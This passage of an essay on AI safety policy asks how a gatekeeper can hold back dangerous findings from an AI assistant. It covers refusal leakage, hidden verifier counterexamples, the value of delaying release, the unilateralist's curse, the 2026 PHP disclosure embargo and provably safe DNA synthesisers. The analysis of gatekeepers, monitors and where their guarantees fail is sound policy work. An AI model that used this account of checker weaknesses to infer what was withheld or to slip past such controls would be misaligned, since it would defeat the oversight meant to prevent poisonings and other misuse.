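Hashed lists would also be harder to use for reports than for DNA, because a hash detects only exact matches. SecureDNA's designers could compute many dangerous variants of a sequence in advance, but nobody can list every way of wording a finding.

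Refusals disclose information too. Suppose one in forty compounds is hazardous, and the gatekeeper blocks 90% of reports on hazardous compounds and 1% of reports on harmless ones. When it blocks a report, the probability that the compound is hazardous rises from 2.5% to

(0.025 × 0.9) / (0.025 × 0.9 + 0.975 × 0.01) ≈ 70%.

A more accurate gatekeeper makes this worse. If it blocked only 0.1% of harmless reports, a refusal would raise the probability to about 96%.

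Random blanks avoid the problem, provided the mechanism withholds harmless answers as often as dangerous ones. Glukhov and colleagues' guarantee for the random mechanism assumes that a blank reveals nothing about the hazardous question. If the company used the mechanism only for suspicious questions, to inconvenience the chemists less, a user who received a blank would learn that the question was suspicious.

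The most revealing output of a verifier may be its explanation of a failure. When a proof fails, a verifier can often produce a *counterexample*, a specific case in which the specification does not hold. Engineers value counterexamples because they show what to repair, and Ammann wants the British programme's tools to retrieve them and feed them into the next round of AI search. For a specification that forbids poisonings, a counterexample would describe how someone could use the report to poison people. The company would have to keep it inside the checker and return only "rejected". The assistant would then have little guidance for writing an acceptable report, and every further attempt would disclose a little more about what the checker forbids.

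### Certificates that hide what they certify

The drug company may need to convince a regulator that a report passed its checks without showing the report to anyone else. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems. She expects that work on zero-knowledge proofs will help but that researchers will have to adapt it to proofs of this size and kind.

Google's proof is a working example on a smaller scale. Trail of Bits, a security company, explains the principle in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) with a program that adds two private numbers. The user publishes the result, 5, and a proof that the program ran correctly. A checker can be sure that the numbers add up to 5 but cannot tell whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Google's private input was a quantum circuit. The program tested the circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counted its operations.

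About two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof of a fake circuit that appeared better than Google's by every measure. The circuit broke the rules of quantum computing, but Google's verification code accepted the proof because Trail of Bits engineers had exploited bugs in Google's program. Google has since fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs do not remove the need for trust, since people who would have trusted scientific experts now have to trust programming languages, compilers and cryptographers.

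The engineers found the bugs only because Google had published its testing program with good documentation. Publishing it was safe because the program's rules for a valid circuit are harmless. A drug company's rules would have to describe the findings that a report must not contain, so publishing the rules for outsiders to check would disclose those findings. If the company kept the rules secret, the certificate would prove only that the report had passed a test the regulator had never seen.

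## Delaying or restricting an output while defences are built

A gatekeeper that blocks the drug-research report today can still release it next year. Holding the report back therefore keeps the system in a recoverable state, but forgoes whatever good the report would have done in the meantime. Economists worked out how to weigh that loss about fifty years ago, for decisions about wilderness and dams.

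### Why waiting can be worth more than releasing

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when a society should develop a natural area if it does not yet know how much people will later value it. A government that preserves a valley can still choose to dam it next year, but it cannot undo the damage once the dam is built. They showed that if better information is coming, the government should count the loss of that choice against developing now, even if it is not averse to risk. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Henry (1974) similarly showed that someone who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average before picking the best option will choose the irreversible one too often.

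Suppose the report is worth 10 to patients, in any convenient unit, and has a 4% chance of causing a loss of 200. Releasing it now is worth

10 − 0.04 × 200 = 2.

A company that compared this only with permanent silence, which is worth 0, would release the report. But suppose its toxicologists could run a test that settles whether the finding is dangerous, and the delay would cost a tenth of the benefit. There is a 96% chance that the test clears the report, which is then worth 9. Otherwise the company withholds it. Waiting is worth

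0.96 × 9 = 8.64.

The table adds two other possible results of waiting, and a case in which the chance of the loss is only 0.1%.

| Choice | 4% chance of loss | 0.1% chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2.00 | 9.80 |
| Wait for a decisive test | 8.64 | 8.99 |
| Wait for a defence that cuts the loss to 20 | 8.20 | 8.98 |
| Wait, learn nothing and release anyway | 1.00 | 8.80 |

When the chance of loss is 0.1%, releasing now is best, because the delay would lose more than the test could save. At a chance of about 0.52%, releasing and testing are equally good. The company therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the risk to decide whether to wait, but rough estimates of misuse can easily be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

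If no evidence or defence arrives, the company gains nothing by waiting and later faces the same decision with a smaller benefit. *Quasi-option value* is Arrow and Fisher's term for the part of the value of waiting that comes from learning. Here it is 8.64 − 1 = 7.64.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the test is imperfect or slow. If the test never raises a false alarm but catches only half of dangerous findings, waiting is worth 4.82, and it beats immediate release as long as the test catches more than about 13% of them. If every month of delay removes a tenth of the remaining benefit, it is worth waiting up to 14 months for a decisive test.

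A bigger problem is the limit on what the company can learn. It can test in a laboratory whether the compound is as toxic as the assistant predicted, but it cannot test whether a poisoner will read the report. For that part of the risk, the company would be waiting for someone to develop a defence, such as an antidote.

A gatekeeper can enforce this kind of wait. Under the rule "release nothing containing X until the regulator has approved an antidote", it could check the regulator's signed approval and would not have to predict anything about readers. It would still have to recognise X, which is difficult.

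### When several parties hold the same finding

The company can delay only its own disclosure. If other laboratories have the finding, the delay ends as soon as any of them publishes.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed this situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several well-meaning parties each judge, with some error, whether an action would do more good than harm, and any one of them can take it alone. The action happens even if only the most optimistic of them favours it, so it happens more often than it should, although nobody is reckless.

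Suppose five laboratories hold a finding that none of them should release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

To bring the group's chance back down to 10%, each laboratory would have to reduce its own to about 2.1%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend something similar in their "principle of conformity", which holds that a party in this position should be less willing to act alone than its own judgement suggests. The parties could also talk to one another first, or agree to follow a majority vote. With a vote, at least three of the five would have to be wrong, which has about a 0.9% chance of happening.

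The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block a release, as on a board that requires unanimity. If each of the five had a 10% chance of wrongly vetoing the release of a useful finding, it would stay secret 41% of the time.

The 41% figure assumes that the companies' errors are independent. If all five bought the same verifier and the same world model, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance that at least one of them wrongly releases the output would be close to 10%. Engineers usually want safety systems to differ so that they don't all fail together, but here variety increases the risk because one company's failure is enough to release the information.

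Voting and consultation also require the laboratories to know about one another. A company that asks its rivals whether they have found the cause of the side effect tells them that there is something to find. A trusted intermediary could compare their findings for them. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each told the US government about their cryptographic findings before they made a joint announcement.

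### Staged release and vetted access

In a staged release, the holder gives an output to a small group first and enlarges the group as evidence comes in. With vetted access, the holder also checks who the recipients are and what they want the output for.

OpenAI made staged release well known among AI developers in 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, from smallest to largest, between February and November. It delayed the larger versions to give researchers time to study possible misuse. In August, two outside researchers published their own copy of the largest version before OpenAI had released it, so the schedule gave OpenAI less control than it appeared to.

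Developers now restrict some capabilities by user as well as by date, so that people who can repair software get the strongest tools before people who might attack it. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, describes OpenAI's cybersecurity models as "otherwise-gated" but available to open-source software projects through a programme called Patch the Planet. One such project is PHP, a programming language for websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that the foundation, a non-profit that funds work on the language, had its code scanned with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and uses an OpenAI tool to check reported flaws.

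Each stage of releasing the drug company's finding is permanent for the people it reaches, but releasing in stages limits how many people that is. If each reader has an independent 1% chance of passing the finding to someone outside the group, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten readers and 63% with a hundred. Vetting readers lowers the 1%, though probably not to zero, because honest people make mistakes.

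The first stage can also make the next one safer. Ten vetted toxicologists could discover that the assistant overestimated the danger, or start work on an antidote.

### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Computer security has the most developed procedure for releasing dangerous information in stages, known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who confirm it and write a patch. Everyone involved keeps quiet until an agreed time, which is called an embargo. Shortly before the embargo ends, the maintainers may give the patch to companies that distribute the software or run a lot of it. When it ends, they publish the patch for everyone.

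The embargo has to end when the patch comes out, because the patch itself discloses the flaw. An attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Many finders also set a deadline so that the maintainers cannot put off the repair for ever. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, normally allows 90 days.

In 2024, while repairing a different problem, a developer working for the PHP Foundation noticed the first signs of a flaw in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it, and there was no deadline for fixing it. The security team drafted several repairs, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking older websites or requiring changes to many add-ons written by other programmers. The team decided by consensus and could not agree, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation has since called the delay "a structural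 failure" and started moving the team to majority decisions.

PHP's users were in the bottom row of the earlier table. They waited and got no defence, while the tools for finding the flaw improved. One of the team's own developers had found it, so nobody outside the team was pressing for a date.

That changed on 11 August 2026, when the security firm Calif reported a working attack with the same cause. Calif had found it using the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. The PHP Foundation says that OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and that another firm, Wiz, sent further methods of attack on 24 August. The security staff made the repair their top priority and had it ready in about ten weeks. Meanwhile, OpenAI coordinated a group of researchers and companies, including the internet infrastructure firm Cloudflare, which prepared protections in advance.

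### How the PHP embargo broke

The group planned to publish on 22 October. On 20 October, someone posted the flaws' catalogue numbers on the forum Hacker News and added that attackers could use the flaws to take over servers (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). About 70% of websites whose server language is known use PHP. The user had not meant to cause trouble, and explained in Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* that they had not known about any restrictions.

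PHP's maintainers confirmed that patches were coming and moved the release forward by a day. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, describes two disclosures before the release. Half an hour later, Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack working. The next morning, more than six hours before the new release time, the software company Chainguard published a product containing the patch, which it had received in confidence so that it could prepare. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had decided to publish early because attacks were under way.

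The PHP Foundation objected that it had found no working exploit in public and that anyone could now reverse-engineer the patch while most users were still waiting for it. Both sides may have had their facts right. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, three days before the leak, and an attacker with a private exploit has no reason to publish it. Even so, the case fits the unilateralist's curse well, because many organisations held the patch, they disagreed about whether early release would help, and the one most in favour decided for the rest.

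Lorenc also described how a brief hint was enough to expose flaws in PHP. After a researcher mentioned that a disclosure was coming, he said, his team used a frontier AI model to find the same flaws that night. An embargo used to protect the details of a flaw even when people knew it existed. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky, who had found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into addresses, asked other researchers not to speculate about it in public. The details came out by accident 13 days after the patches. Moussouris, who helped coordinate that disclosure, thinks the research community is now too large for polite requests to work, and that every additional finder raises the chance of a leak.

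Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. The wave of break-ins that many people expected did not come. Nine days later, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, concluded that the embargo had largely held and that coordinated disclosure had worked. He also noted that the flaws were hard to exploit, which probably stopped most attackers regardless of the embargo. Because this difficulty could also explain the good outcome, the case is only moderate evidence for coordinated disclosure.

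It does suggest that an imperfect wait can be better than none. In the drug example, suppose there is a 41% chance that the finding leaks before the test is finished, and that the company then publishes the whole report because it has nothing left to protect. In that case the report is worth 9 − 8 = 1. Waiting is worth

0.59 × 8.64 + 0.41 × 1 ≈ 5.5,

which is still much better than the 2 from releasing at once. The leak leaves the company roughly where an immediate release would have put it. This would be too optimistic if poisoners heard about the leak well before doctors did.

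OpenAI has drawn up a five-stage plan for handling flaws found by AI, based on its experience with PHP. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that the software's maintainers would decide who learns about a flaw first. This seems sensible, since they know who can act on the information, but it adds work for people who already have too much. Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A drug company whose gatekeeper sent every doubtful report to a few toxicologists could create a similar backlog.

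### Barriers that work after disclosure

A patched server is safe from an attacker who knows everything about the flaw. This makes a patch different from every remedy that tries to keep people ignorant, and the small causal model of the poisoning can include the difference. Let B be 1 if some barrier would stop the attempt. The equation becomes

Y = M and (R or L) and not B.

If the barrier is in place (B = 1), the harm does not occur (Y = 0), whether or not the assistant releases the finding. The barrier also protects people from a poisoner who learns of the finding elsewhere, which withholding it cannot do.

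Barriers also change what counts as recoverable. Releasing information permanently violates a specification about who knows it, but a specification about poisonings can still hold afterwards if a barrier that prevents them is in place and stays there.

The condition "stays there" is hard to meet. The patches of October 2026 covered only PHP versions from 8.2 onwards. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Greig also cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable systems may never get a patch. On 19 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP had repaired seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete. A verifier that set B to 1 for every server on 21 October would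 therefore have been wrong about many of them.

Several barriers together can stop more attempts than any one of them. If three barriers each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets through all three. If the same attempts defeat all of them, one in ten gets through.

Verified software is a defence that engineers build before anyone finds a flaw. Both October flaws let an attacker corrupt or misuse a program's memory, and a proof that a program always handles memory correctly would rule out that kind of error. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that such proofs are becoming necessary because powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every weakness in software that lacks them. The PHP case supports the first half of his claim. But an existing system is hard to replace with a verified one because other people's programs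 depend on how the old one behaves, which is also why PHP's repair stalled. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, would welcome much better software security and thinks AI might make it affordable, but he does not regard it as an AI safety programme in itself.

Medicine offers fewer barriers this strong. An antidote makes a poisoning less deadly but doesn't prevent it, and it helps only if a doctor recognises the symptoms in time and the hospital has the drug in stock. Nobody can send an antidote to every potential victim overnight, as a software company can with a patch. Like a patch, an antidote may also reveal information about the threat, because explaining how it works partly explains how the poison works.

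### A synthesiser that makes only approved sequences

Some barriers can be built into the machines a misuser would need. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Omohundro proposed hardware that cannot operate without a proof that it is complying with its rules. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser (a machine that makes DNA to order) that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

Hatfield-Dodds took the proposal to require proof that each piece of DNA is safe for people. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he estimated that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because scientists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Andrew Dickson argued similarly that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells and some harms take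 years to appear.

Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never meant the machine to work out what is safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the machine would make nothing else. If W is the list, the property to prove is

for every order s, if the machine makes s, then s is in W.

A program can check whether a sequence is on a list without using any biology, and engineers have experience of proving such programs correct. People still have to make the biological judgements, but they make them in advance, one sequence at a time, and can leave out any they are unsure about.

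This answers the objection about simulating human bodies. It also avoids the problem of modelling readers, because someone using a synthesiser, like a lift passenger, can choose only what the machine allows. The proof covers every order anyone could place, so the verifier does not have to model who is malicious or what they have read. Hatfield-Dodds argues in the same talk that AI systems built only as tools will not stay that way, since a simple loop turns a tool into an agent. The check on the machine would still apply, because it treats an order from an AI agent like any other.

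The list does not remove Dickson's other objection, that proofs apply to symbols and a synthesiser is a physical object. A proof about its software does not cover someone who opens the case and connects the pumps to a different computer. Omohundro accepts that physical attacks require a model of the device and of what attackers can do to it. He and Tegmark suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys. The guarantee would then depend on that model being accurate, which makes it weaker than "cannot" suggests, but a model of a sealed device is far easier to check than a model of a reader's intentions.

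Dickson also argues that such proofs would be so valuable that, if they were at all practical, somebody would already have produced some for drones or DNA synthesisers. This is a fair reason for scepticism, but a weaker one than when he wrote, because AI has since made proofs much easier to find. Synthesiser makers also have little commercial reason to pay for them, since most of the harm from misuse would fall on other people.

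Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues more modestly that the approach deserves serious investment as part of a portfolio, not that it is a complete answer to AI risk. Hatfield-Dodds likes the plan to monitor systems for errors in the world model, but objects that monitors would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Ammann's position seems consistent, because the guarantee holds only relative to that model, but his remark shows how misleading the word "guaranteed" can be. For the synthesiser, a monitor could detect the machine using more raw material than its approved orders required.

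Even if nobody tampers with anything, the proof covers only what one machine makes, not what somebody might do by combining approved products. Older machines would have no such check, and a country that did not require it could become the obvious place to buy a machine without it. A strict list also blocks every new sequence until the board has looked at it, and many researchers want new sequences.

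For the drug-research finding, the nearest equivalent would be a control on materials. A poisoner who has read the report still needs the compound, so the company could lock up its own stock and ask suppliers to check who is buying. It would have to tell the suppliers which compound to watch, but it could reveal less by adding the compound to a long list of controlled substances without saying why.

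### What withholding costs

The worked example used a single figure for the harm from delay, a tenth of the benefit, as if everyone shared that harm equally. In practice, patients who take a drug with the side effect while the report is on hold bear most of it, and they don't know that the report is being withheld.

Withholding the finding also harms research. Other scientists may spend months on compounds the company already knows to be dangerous. As with the withheld toxin sequence, they also cannot correct the finding if it is wrong.

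Defence can also be slower. An embargo protects people only if it includes those who can build the defence. PHP's group included the researchers who found the flaws, the maintainers and some of the largest internet companies, and it produced a patch. A drug company might not know who is best placed to develop an antidote, and if it consulted nobody for fear of a leak, its situation would again be the one in the bottom row of the table.

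Vetted access creates inequality even when it works. According to Whittaker, the plan for PHP was to get the fix to the biggest web hosts before the public release. This protected the most servers for each additional person told the secret, but people running small websites had to wait, and learned of the danger from the leak. Restricted AI models create the same inequality, because a project outside an access programme must defend itself with weaker tools than the best-funded defenders have, and possibly weaker than its attackers have.

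The company can reduce these costs by delaying only part of the report. Suppose a bare warning to avoid the compound provides 7 of the 10 units of benefit and carries no risk, while the explanation provides the other 3 and carries all of it. If the company issues the warning at once and holds the explanation until the test is finished, the result is worth

7 + 0.96 × 0.9 × 3 ≈ 9.6,

compared with 8.64 for delaying everything. "No risk" is too generous, since Lorenc's team needed only a hint. But the warning could carry an expected loss of almost 1 before delaying the whole report became the better choice.
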